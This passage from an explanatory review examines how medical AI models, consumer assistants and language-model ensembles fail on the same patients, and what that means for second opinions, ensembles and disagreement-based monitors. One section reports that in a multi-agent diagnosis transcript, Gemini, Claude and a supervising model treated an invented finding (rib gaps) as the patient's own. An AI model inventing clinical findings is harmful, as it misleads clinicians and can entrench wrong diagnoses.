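Models with the same starting point stayed as similar as before, while those with different starting points became much more alike. On polyps, the effective number was 1.63 at one rate and 1.55 at the other, barely changed from 1.56. Keeping the encoders frozen but replacing the simple head with a more elaborate one also raised the correlation between different encoders on the optic cup, to 0.64.

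This is probably because all the models learn from the same labelled images. With frozen features and a simple head, each encoder's weaknesses show up in its outlines. Further training on shared examples may remove many of these weaknesses, leaving errors on the images that are hard for all the models. Results from nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation method that configures itself to the data, fit this explanation. It outlined the optic cup well, with an average Dice of 0.86, but five nnU-Net models trained on different portions of the data counted as only 1.26 models.

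Bommasani and colleagues found less homogeneous outcomes with fine-tuning than with frozen features, but they compared models built on one encoder for different tasks. Choi and colleagues studied different encoders trained for one task, which is the situation of a hospital that wants a second opinion on a scan. However, their fine-tuning runs were short and their images were small and two-dimensional. They chose their 11 encoders partly because the weights were public, and none was a commercial diagnostic product.

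### Seven AI assistants and 32 patients

Patients and junior doctors can also get a second opinion from a general-purpose AI assistant. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested the consumer versions of seven assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek, on 32 real cases. Most were orthopaedic and came with an X-ray. An orthopaedic surgeon graded every answer against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

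Only 47 of the 224 answers passed, and no assistant passed more than 8 of the 32 cases. All seven failed the same 11 cases, often by making the same mistake. On one hip X-ray, for example, they all missed a second fracture. In another case, a woman had fallen three years after a knee replacement, and most of the assistants reported a fracture around the implant but disagreed about which bone it was in.

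All seven assistants failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, but each failed at least three-quarters of the cases, so all seven would fail about six together even if their failures were unrelated. Any two assistants got the same verdict (both passing or both failing) on 74.4% of cases on average, compared with 66.8% expected under independence, which gives a kappa of about 0.23. If one assistant had failed a case, a second had roughly a 16% chance of passing it, compared with 21% under independence. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion, but on their figures this is mainly because all seven did badly on these cases.

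The assistants' wrong answers were more alike than their verdicts. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority chose the same wrong option, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to similar training data. But several of the wrong options were answers that assistants had given when asked the question without options. The test was partly built from the assistants' known mistakes, so it probably exaggerates how often they would agree on a wrong answer elsewhere.

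However, random variation in the answers makes the assistants look more independent than they are. Each assistant answered each case once, and some gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Six of the scenarios appear twice, as a multiple-choice question and as an open one, and in 16 of the 42 comparisons an assistant passed one version and failed the other. Because of these repeats, the test has only 26 distinct scenarios, and two of the 11 shared failures concern the same child.

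The cases were also deliberately hard. Each had a feature that the clinicians expected to mislead a pattern-matching system, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary practice. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown whether their failures would have overlapped as much, as the dermatologists' did. Outsiders cannot check most of the cases, because 28 of the 32 are unpublished. One of the three authors is affiliated with a company, FutrBridge, and the three may sell evaluations on the unpublished cases to AI developers, which gives them an interest in a test that current systems fail. They report no funding from any vendor whose systems they tested.

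### Language models from different companies

There is much more evidence on language models answering exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

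Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Jo and colleagues showed that allowing for difficulty can remove much of this apparent excess.

Kim and colleagues also examined which models' errors matched most. Holding accuracy constant, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 points more often in the second. Accuracy mattered more than company in the first set, where raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation was associated with about 5 points more agreement, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. More accurate models therefore tend to share more of their remaining mistakes, much as Knight and Leveson suspected of well-tested programs. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern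 gives no reason to expect newer and better ones to be more independent.

Models that all fail the same question do not always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 older models all failed 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others fewer than half did. If two models give different wrong diagnoses, the clinician has a reason to look again, but if they give the same one, their agreement may reassure the clinician.

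### Predicting shared failure

Similarities in how models are built may help predict which ones will fail together before they are tested on patients. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained a range of models on the same data and found that similar methods made similar errors. For example, the errors of two kinds of decision-tree model were strongly correlated, as were those of two neural networks. They also built eight models to predict house prices, leaving a different input out of each, and the errors of all eight still had moderate to strong correlations. The three researchers work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, which have an interest in claims that arrive together.

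If clinical models behave like the models Li and colleagues studied, two products that differ only in whether they use one blood test may offer little protection against each other's mistakes. But the researchers used no medical data and kept their training sets small to save computing time.

Buyers of commercial language models seldom have such details. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore tried to infer how similar two models are from the text they produce. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then ran the answers through file-compression software. If two texts follow the same patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. With C for compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is:

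distance = [C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Texts can also seem close because they use the same characters in similar proportions. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled each text, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distances that the scrambled versions could explain.

The remaining distance weakly predicted shared failure on ten separate sets of questions. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, its rank correlation with shared wrong answers was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. Beyond-chance agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the most distant pairs as among the closest. Without the scrambling step, more distant models instead shared slightly more failures, so the simpler measure would have steered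 a buyer towards the wrong pairs.

None of the ten question sets was clinical. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether combining distant models works better than combining close ones. For now, their method might help a hospital shortlist language models, but it cannot replace a test on patients.

### Can a buyer tell from the vendors' names?

Two products from one company are somewhat more likely to share errors, but different company names are poor evidence that two products fail independently. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

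Medical imaging models can also be related. Choi and colleagues note that RAD-DINO, an encoder pretrained on medical images, shares its lineage with the general-purpose DINOv2. They compared two freely available systems for outlining abdominal organs, TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator. The correlation between the two systems' scores was 0.98 on CT scans and 0.92 on MRI, and a pool of two MRSegmentator models and one TotalSegmentator model was equivalent to 1.07 uncorrelated models on CT and 1.27 on MRI. Although their names don't show it, both systems belong to the nnU-Net family, and MRSegmentator's developers prepared some of their training labels with TotalSegmentator's help.

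A hospital could ask each vendor which checkpoint it started from, what data it trained on and who or what produced the labels. The answers would expose near-duplicates but would not show how strongly the models' failures are correlated, since failures of models built from unrelated encoders ranged from nearly independent to strongly correlated, depending on the task. Choi and colleagues recommend running the candidates on the same held-out cases and reporting both their accuracy and how often they fail together.

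That test needs many patients. In the invented screening programme, the first model missed only ten cancers among 10,000 mammograms. If a second model misses five of those ten, then over many more patients it could plausibly repeat anywhere from about 24% to 76% of the first model's misses. The hospital would also need another way to find out about all ten cancers.

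## Do ensembles of different models diagnose better?

A hospital can combine the outputs of several models instead of choosing one. Such an ensemble can usually correct an error only if at least one member gets the case right, so engineers try to build models that fail on different patients. They also need a rule for combining the outputs that lets correct ones outweigh wrong ones.

### Building the members and combining them

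The easiest way to build an ensemble is to train one network several times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Engineers can also train each member on a different portion of the records or at a different hospital, build the members on different encoders, or buy them from different vendors. Each method can remove only the errors that come from what it varies.

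| What differs between members | Errors it can remove | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Anything missing from the data or the encoder's features |
| Portion of the training records | Quirks of particular records | Patient groups missing from the whole collection |
| Hospital where each member is trained | Effects of one hospital's scanners, patients or labelling habits | Diagnostic mistakes common to all the hospitals |
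| Encoder or architecture | Loss of detail in one network | Mistakes in shared labels |
| Vendor | Possibly all of the above | Effects of any components the vendors share |

Combining models that differ only slightly may do little to improve diagnosis. In the CoFailMed audit, models that differed only in their random seeds failed on nearly the same images. If the models are instead trained at separate hospitals, and only one hospital has had cases of a rare condition, its model may be the only one to recognise it, and the others will outvote it.

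The simplest ways to combine models are averaging and voting, which can give different answers. Suppose three models score a patient at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and the hospital acts on scores above 0.5. Under averaging, the hospital acts because the mean score is 0.53. Under majority voting, it doesn't, because only one of the three scores is above 0.5. Averaging can let one extreme score outweigh two moderate ones, whether or not the extreme score is right.

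A trained combiner is a small model that takes the members' scores as inputs and learns from past patients how much weight to give each. It can learn that a high score from one particular member usually means cancer, even when the other members' scores are low. But training it requires data from patients with known diagnoses, and the weights may no longer be appropriate after a software update or a change of scanner.

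### Training several models on one dataset

A developer often has only one dataset on which to train every model in an ensemble. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study whether such a developer can train several accurate models that are no more likely to all fail the same person than models trained on separate datasets. Their answer depends on whether the errors come from the sample of records or from random choices in training.

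Errors from the sample are the harder kind to remove. Suppose one record in 1,000 shows a rare form of a disease. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and in that case every model trained on the dataset may miss it, however many there are. To get that chance below 1%, the developer needs about 4,600 records. In general, if a share p of records shows the rare form, then:

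chance that N records contain no example = (1 − p)^N

Cohen and colleagues use this to prove a limit on what any training method can do. For some learning problems, getting the chance that all the models fail a particular person down to γ takes more data than ordinary accuracy does, by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). The proof covers the worst case, and in practice a model may recognise a rare form of a disease because it resembles a common one.

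Errors that come from the random seed are easier to remove, because each new training run is a new chance to get the patient right. Cohen and colleagues show this for methods that are replicable, meaning that with the same seed they would usually give a patient the same prediction even if they learned from a fresh sample of records. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that is wrong about the patient, and let ρ be the chance that two fresh samples lead to different predictions under the same seed. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets:

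chance that all k models fail the patient ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, five runs would all fail the patient at most 0.24% of the time, on at least 90% of datasets. A stable method can produce varied models because, when the prediction hardly depends on the sample, an error comes mostly from an unlucky seed, and five seeds are seldom all unlucky. However, replicable methods need far more data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more efficient to train each model on a separate sample, unless a developer wants replicability for another reason.

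They also discuss splitting a fixed dataset in half and training one model on each half. In the worst case, the two models fail together less often than a single model trained on all the data fails, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. This result assumes that some rule the models can learn classifies everyone correctly. Medical labels contain mistakes, and Cohen and colleagues note that noisy labels can themselves make models fail together.

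A shared encoder is another source of errors that models have in common. Suppose one in ten of the encoders a developer might use discards a detail that is essential for diagnosing a certain patient, and only models built on those encoders miss the diagnosis. Two models built on one shared encoder would then both miss it 10% of the time, compared with 1% for two models built on separately trained encoders.

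### Ensembles that read medical images

DREAM, which runs open contests in biomedical computing, carried out an early large test of a medical ensemble. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which took place in 2016 and 2017 and attracted 126 teams. Each team built an algorithm to estimate the chance that a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of her mammogram. The organisers tested the final 31 entries on 25,657 women in Washington state, 283 of whom had cancer.

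The eight best teams then refined their algorithms together, and the organisers joined these with a trained combiner, a logistic regression. With s₁ to s₈ for the eight scores, w₁ to w₈ for their weights and b for a constant, it calculates:

chance of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + … + w₈s₈))

The training also included a penalty that shrinks the weights and can set some of them to zero.

An ensemble of eight cancer-detection algorithms had an area under the curve of 0.895, compared with 0.858 for the best single team. Some of the improvement may have come from the teams' later refinements. The area under the curve also does not show whether the algorithms missed the same cancers.

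In the study by Schaffter and colleagues, no single algorithm outperformed the radiologists, but specificity rose when the radiologist's decision was added as a ninth input. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* points out that this kind of ensemble does not reduce radiologists' workload, because they must still read every examination.

More recent ensembles often combine encoders instead of finished diagnoses. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology*, combined five independently trained encoders for microscope slides of tissue. They trained their system, ELF, on 53,699 slides to merge the encoders' features into one description of each slide. They then trained a classifier on these descriptions to sort brain tumours into 30 types, and tested it on 573 slides. ELF's balanced accuracy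 (the share of slides classified correctly within each type, averaged over the types) was 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the best single encoder.

Using five different encoders gave little benefit without a good way to combine them. COBRAII, an earlier method of combining the same five encoders, scored 0.706 on the brain tumours, hardly better than the best single encoder. Even when retrained on about as many slides as ELF, COBRAII averaged 0.688 across six classification tasks, compared with 0.775 for ELF.

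Adding more encoders also soon brought little further benefit. Luo and colleagues tried every combination of their five encoders and found that the gains tapered off beyond four. *GAS-MIL* (2025), which merges encoders differently, reports that three did about as well as six on PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies. Correlated errors would produce this pattern, as the formula for the effective number of models shows. Luo and colleagues found that the five encoders weighted different areas of a slide, but two encoders can rely on different tissue and still misclassify the same patient.

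### Twenty-eight forecasts of COVID-19

Forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic show how much correlation between models can reduce the benefit of an ensemble. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined 28 models' forecasts of deaths. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) compares the combined forecast with a baseline that assumes the latest figure will continue. The median model's error was 13% smaller than the baseline's, the best single model's was 33% smaller, and the ensemble's was 34% smaller.

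Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 models, each only 5% better than the baseline, could together have been 97% better if their errors were unbiased and uncorrelated. This figure is too high because they divide the size of the error by 28. Averaging 28 uncorrelated forecasts divides the variance by 28, which reduces the typical error by a factor of √28, or about 5.3. The improvement would be about 82%, still far more than the 34% the ensemble achieved.

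Correlated errors could explain nearly all of the shortfall. Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of a subset of the models. At that level, 28 models are equivalent to about 1.6 uncorrelated ones, and averaging models that are each 13% better than the baseline gives an ensemble about 32% better. The close match with the actual 34% is partly luck, because that figure comes from forecasts of deaths and the correlations come from forecasts of cases.

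Dudley and Eisenberg say the overlap arose because most forecasters used the same counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths, and tuned their models to be accurate individually. When they sorted the models into four families, the average correlation within a family was 0.91. They suggest combining similar models first, so that a large family does not dominate the ensemble, and giving more weight to models whose errors differ from the others'. A hospital could apply the same idea by choosing a second diagnostic model for its ability to diagnose patients the first one gets wrong, instead of for its overall accuracy.

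The ensemble was still useful because nobody knew in advance which model would perform best. But combining models did not guarantee first place. The agency's influenza ensemble ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022.

### Language models that confer

An ensemble of language models can also work by discussion. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models act as doctors and a fourth as their supervisor. The doctor models took turns in a fixed order, each receiving the whole conversation so far and producing a ranked list of diagnoses with brief reasons. The supervisor gave feedback, ended the discussion when the list had settled or after 13 turns, and wrote the final list.

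The three doctors were either copies of one model or one model each from OpenAI (o4-mini), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude 4.5 Sonnet), all since superseded. Every doctor had the same instructions, and o4-mini supervised all the main runs. The RareBench collection supplied 498 cases of rare disease in three sets: MME (40), HMS (88) and LIRICAL (370). The DiagnosisArena collection supplied 165 complex case reports that medical journals had published in 2024. The models could list ten diagnoses for a RareBench case and five for a DiagnosisArena case. The researchers used o4-mini to mark the answers, and a physician reviewed the marking of the HMS set.

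| Set-up | RareBench: right diagnosis first | RareBench: in the top ten | DiagnosisArena: right diagnosis first | DiagnosisArena: in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemini alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude alone | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% | 29.7% |
| Three o4-minis | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Three Geminis | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
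| Three Claudes | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| One of each | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% | 49.1% |

The mixed team scored highest in every column, but some of its leads were tiny. On DiagnosisArena, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 cases, compared with 59 for the three o4-minis. On LIRICAL, the largest rare-disease set, Gemini alone ranked the right diagnosis first slightly more often than the mixed team (36.2% compared with 35.7%). The mixed team's clearest gain was in the top-ten lists for rare diseases, where it was about four points ahead of the best single-vendor team. When the researchers replaced scoring by o4-mini with automatic matching of disease names, every set-up scored much lower on RareBench, but the mixed team still came first overall.

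Using three copies of one model sometimes made diagnosis worse. Three copies of Gemini listed the right rare disease less often than one did, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the copies reinforcing each other's mistakes.

The comparison is not clean, because the supervisor, o4-mini, probably contributed diagnoses too. Gemini and Claude alone each put the right diagnosis first in only about 20% of DiagnosisArena cases. In single-vendor teams of three supervised by o4-mini, they reached 33% to 34%, about the same as o4-mini alone. The "single-vendor" Gemini and Claude teams thus included a second vendor's model.

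The MME set allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers repeated the test with each model as supervisor. With a supervisor from the same vendor, the single-vendor teams put the right diagnosis first in 15% (o4-mini), 32.5% (Gemini) and 27.5% (Claude) of cases. The mixed team did so in 40% to 42.5%, depending on the supervisor. This supports mixing vendors, although the lead over the Gemini team is only three or four of the 40 cases.

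In one MME case, the mixed team reached the correct diagnosis, which the three o4-minis never listed. The patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal chest, caused by cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that leaves gaps in the ribs. In the mixed team, o4-mini also missed the syndrome at first, but Gemini ranked it third, Claude kept it there, and o4-mini then moved it to first.

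However, the transcript shows some faulty reasoning. The prompt described the patient's chest only as abnormal. Gemini mentioned rib gaps as a typical sign of the syndrome, then in its next turn treated them as a finding in this patient. Claude and the supervisor did the same. The right diagnosis already ranked first by then, but an invented finding could just as easily entrench a wrong one.

In an HMS case, the majority led a mixed team to drop a correct diagnosis. The patient had kidney damage, stretch marks and high levels of uric acid and blood fats. The correct diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. o4-mini ranked it first both alone and in a team of three. In the mixed team, o4-mini again ranked it first, but Gemini ranked it sixth and Claude listed hormonal and metabolic diseases instead. o4-mini had dropped it by its next turn, and the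 final list did not include it.

The mixed team rescued more cases than it lost overall, but losses were common. In 6.8% to 14.1% of all cases in the HMS, LIRICAL and DiagnosisArena sets, the best single model or single-vendor team found the right diagnosis and the mixed team did not. On HMS, the mixed team rescued exactly as many cases as it lost compared with the three o4-minis. On MME, Yuan and colleagues report that it rescued 22.5% of cases and lost none compared with the best single model. That would put its top-ten score 22.5 points above that model's, but the best single model, Gemini, was only 17.5 points below the mixed team. The reported figures do fit Claude, which was 22.5 points below.

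A hospital could avoid some of these losses by collecting each model's list of diagnoses before the models exchange answers, then merging the lists or showing them to the clinician separately. Yuan and colleagues did not test merging these initial lists, so their study does not show whether the discussion itself improved the diagnoses.

### One ensemble for every hospital

If an ensemble does better than its members, every hospital has a reason to use the same one, which would create a new monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this need not be worse than polyculture, because a shared ensemble can in principle reproduce whatever decisions the separate models would have made. It may even do better, because every decision can draw on all the models' information.

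They tested this argument in a simulation of hiring with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true quality had a standard deviation of 1, and firms' estimates of it contained random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the monoculture, all the firms shared one estimate of each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, and in the ensemble, all the firms used the average of those separate estimates. Over 1,000 runs, firms using the ensemble hired the best candidates on average. Firms with separate models did almost as well, and firms sharing one model did somewhat worse than that.

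Hedden and Raghavan's simulation assumes that the separate models' errors are independent, which they call implausible. Averaging ten independent estimates would reduce the error's standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.16. If the errors were as correlated as those of the COVID-19 models, the standard deviation would fall only to about 0.40, and the shared ensemble would have much less advantage over a single shared model.

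Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that such ensembles are practical. In hiring, one firm may give candidates a personality test while another searches their social media, and a central developer may not find it worthwhile to collect both kinds of data. A diagnostic ensemble has the same difficulty if one of its models needs a blood test that some hospitals do not routinely order. Running several models also costs more than running one.

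They leave medicine to future work but concede that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people from film prizes, because one actor can win every jury's prize. Diagnosis also lacks the fixed number of places that protects job-seekers in their argument.

Whether patients gain from a shared ensemble depends on how many hospitals they visit. The figures below are for a cancer that each of three models misses 10% of the time, and a patient who takes the same images to every hospital and is diagnosed if any hospital flags them. The ensemble decides by majority vote. The last two columns are based on the earlier example, in which nine-tenths of cancers are easy for every model and one-tenth are hard.

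| Share of cancers missed | Unrelated failures, one visit | Unrelated failures, three visits | Easy and hard cancers, one visit | Easy and hard cancers, three visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model at every hospital | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same ensemble at every hospital | 2.8% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| A different model at each hospital | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 5.5% |

The ensemble is better for patients who get only one reading, but those who seek further opinions do better with different models. When some cancers are hard for every model to diagnose, the ensemble loses most of its advantage on the first visit, while different models still help considerably over three visits.

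An ensemble that flagged a patient whenever any of its three models did would miss as few cancers on the first visit as separate hospitals using those models would miss after three visits. But if each model wrongly flags 10% of healthy people and these errors are independent, the ensemble would wrongly flag about 27% of healthy people. With different models at different hospitals, only people who seek more opinions face the extra risk of a false alarm.

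A shared ensemble could also make its mistakes harder to discover. Hedden and Raghavan consider a similar problem perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In another simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky early run could lead them all to abandon the better option. Separate groups that did not see each other's results were more likely to produce, between them, enough evidence to identify the better option.

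Something similar could happen in screening, where doctors rarely biopsy a woman whose mammogram a model has cleared. If every hospital uses the same ensemble, the cancers it misses may stay hidden until they cause symptoms. Hospitals with different models would send somewhat different women for biopsy, and some of those biopsies would reveal cancers that another hospital's model had missed. To learn as much with one shared ensemble, a health system would have to investigate some of the women the ensemble clears.

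## Should clinicians see the models' disagreements?

When only one model in an ensemble identifies a rare disease and the others outvote it, the clinician never sees that diagnosis. The system could instead keep the models' answers separate and show the clinician where they differ. In March 2026, researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm published a detailed proposal for doing this, called MEDLEY.

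### How MEDLEY sorts the answers

*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) describes a system that works in three stages. First, many different models receive the same patient's details in parallel, and the system records each model's architecture, version and training origin. Software then counts how many models suggest each diagnosis and sorts the diagnoses into three categories. Finally, the clinician sees the diagnoses by category, with notes on the models behind each one. The thresholds for 30 models are as follows.

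| Category | Share of models suggesting the diagnosis | Votes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | At least 30% | 9 or more |
| Alternative | 10–29% | 3 to 8 |
| Minority | Under 10% | 1 or 2 |

A diagnosis is primary if at least nine of the 30 models suggest it. Because each model can suggest several diagnoses, a patient may have more than one primary diagnosis.

The count depends on recognising when two names mean the same disease. If ten models suggest the same disease, but six use one name and four use another, the display will show two alternatives instead of one primary diagnosis. Abtahi and colleagues propose grouping synonyms to prevent this. In their demonstrator, one language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet by default) assembled all the answers into a report, so readers still received the separate opinions through a single model.

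### Nine votes from one model

A vote share counts every model as a separate opinion. If nine of the 30 models are near-copies, such as slightly adjusted versions of one product, and all make the same mistake, they outvote eight separately built models that agree on the correct diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Counting all 30 models | Counting the near-copies as one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, from nine near-copies | 9 of 30 (30%), primary | 1 of 22 (5%), minority |
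| Right, from eight separately built models | 8 of 30 (27%), alternative | 8 of 22 (36%), primary |

Models that are similar but not identical also make the count misleading. At an average correlation of 0.5, 30 models provide less independent evidence than two uncorrelated ones, so 60% agreement among them would be little more stable than a result from two models.

The notes on each model's origin should help clinicians spot this, but Abtahi and colleagues had no detailed documentation of how their models were trained, so they inferred what they could from release dates, model sizes and countries of origin. Vendors' names are not a reliable guide either. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* compared ten versions of language models on ambiguous case descriptions. The two that agreed most, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, were from different companies and had a kappa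 of 0.835. Two versions of Mistral had a kappa of 0.010, which is barely more agreement than chance would predict. A hospital whose own tests reveal near-copies could give them a single shared vote.

### The example of familial Mediterranean fever

Abtahi and colleagues use an invented patient to illustrate what a single model might miss. He is a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and a fever that comes and goes. Four models trained on different populations each give a different diagnosis: viral myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), an anxiety disorder and familial Mediterranean fever. The last is an inherited disease that causes repeated attacks of fever and inflammation, mostly in people of Mediterranean or Middle Eastern descent. A system with one model would show only myocarditis, while MEDLEY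 also shows familial Mediterranean fever, with a note that a regional model suggested it. The doctor can then order a genetic test.

In this example, each of the four diagnoses has 25% of the votes, so all four are classed as alternatives. If the regional model were one of 30 and no other model agreed with it, its diagnosis would have 3% and fall into the minority category. Adding more general-purpose models moves a diagnosis made only by a specialist model further down the list.

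The researchers also built a demonstrator with more than 30 general-purpose language models and ran it on 12 synthetic cases. In a case of familial Mediterranean fever, 63% of the models named the disease, which made it a primary diagnosis. European models mentioned it least, at 2.0 mentions per model compared with 5.6 for American models. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi recalled a case in which one model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean flagged a genetic condition that all the others missed. His story resembles the invented four-model example, but it would suggest the opposite of the demonstrator's regional result for familial Mediterranean fever.

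The demonstrator used no patient data, and nobody has validated MEDLEY in a clinic. Abtahi and colleagues say their figures describe how the models behaved and should not be read as evidence of accuracy or safety. Some case labels also differ from the models' primary diagnoses, and the paper does not explain why. In the case labelled sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can damage the heart, the primary diagnosis was heart failure, with 95% agreement. In the case labelled Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body and can cause psychiatric symptoms, it was post-traumatic stress disorder, with 90% agreement. If the labels are the intended diagnoses, some of the models' strongest agreement was in cases where they had missed the underlying disease.

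### Disagreement as a trigger for review

Disagreement can also serve as a simple warning. The hospital runs extra models alongside its main one, and when they disagree with it, the clinician gets a message to look more closely. This works even with a commercial product whose internal workings the hospital cannot inspect.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built such a monitor for a commercial system that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. They trained five networks on 18,370 public scans to do the same task, then compared the networks' results with the commercial system's on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

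| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The detector was right on 91% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and on 65% of the scans where at least one disagreed, so disagreement was a useful sign that the detector might be wrong. But in 138 of the detector's 592 errors, or 23%, all five networks made the same error. The study's totals imply that 117 of these were bleeds that the detector and every network missed.

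This kind of monitor fails when all the models make the same error, because the hospital gets no warning and the radiologist has more reason to trust the wrong answer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could give clinicians false confidence. Most of the 138 scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one, so the difficulty of the scans probably explains much of the overlap in errors. Shared components may also explain some of it, since all five networks were trained on the same set of scans. The researchers did not know whether the commercial detector had also been trained on them.

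Language models have the same weakness. In ClinEdge, most of the seven assistants chose the same wrong options. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), the diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another.

A hospital must also decide how much disagreement should trigger a review. If disagreement from a single network were enough, radiologists would have to re-examine 1,302 of the 2,919 scans, or 45%. Fang and colleagues chose stricter rules. When the detector reported no bleed, they flagged the scan only if all five networks detected one. When it reported a bleed, they flagged the scan if at least three networks disagreed.

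The value of these flags depended on how common bleeds were. When 5% of scans had bleeds, flags on the detector's positive answers improved accuracy by 38% relative to the detector alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Flags on its negative answers improved accuracy by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Both gains depend on radiologists correcting every error the monitor flags, which the study did not test. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a later policy brief from the same team, adds that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

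Asking one model the same question several times reveals little about how much physicians disagree, though it is cheaper than running six models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical decision to 12 language models ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Physicians disagreed with one another far more, typically splitting by the equivalent of about 72 to 28, and the models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. A model that repeats its answer may therefore look certain about a decision on which physicians are split.

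### Lists of possible diagnoses

A single model can also show uncertainty by listing more than one diagnosis. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. Suppose a hospital wants the list to contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. It runs the model on 99 past patients and notes the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, which might be 14%. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 14%. The list may therefore have only one diagnosis in a clear case but four in an ambiguous one.

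The 90% is an average, and it holds only if new patients resemble the past ones. Lists can include the right diagnosis for 90% of patients overall and still omit it for most patients in a small group. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee looks the same for any number of past patients, which may encourage clinicians to use too few. If a hospital used only nine, its lists would have a one-in-twenty chance of containing the right diagnosis less than 72% of the time.

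A list of possible labels can include the right one even when the model's top answer is wrong. In the cancer classification tasks of *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the list did so in 79.7% of those cases, but omitted the right label in the other fifth. One breast cancer patient's list showed that the prediction for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, was uncertain and that the patient needed further laboratory tests.

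The uncertainty shown to clinicians may also differ from a specialist's own. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, experts labelled small sections of cervical images, sometimes with more than one label. The model's lists of possible labels exactly matched the experts' sets in only about a third of the sections.

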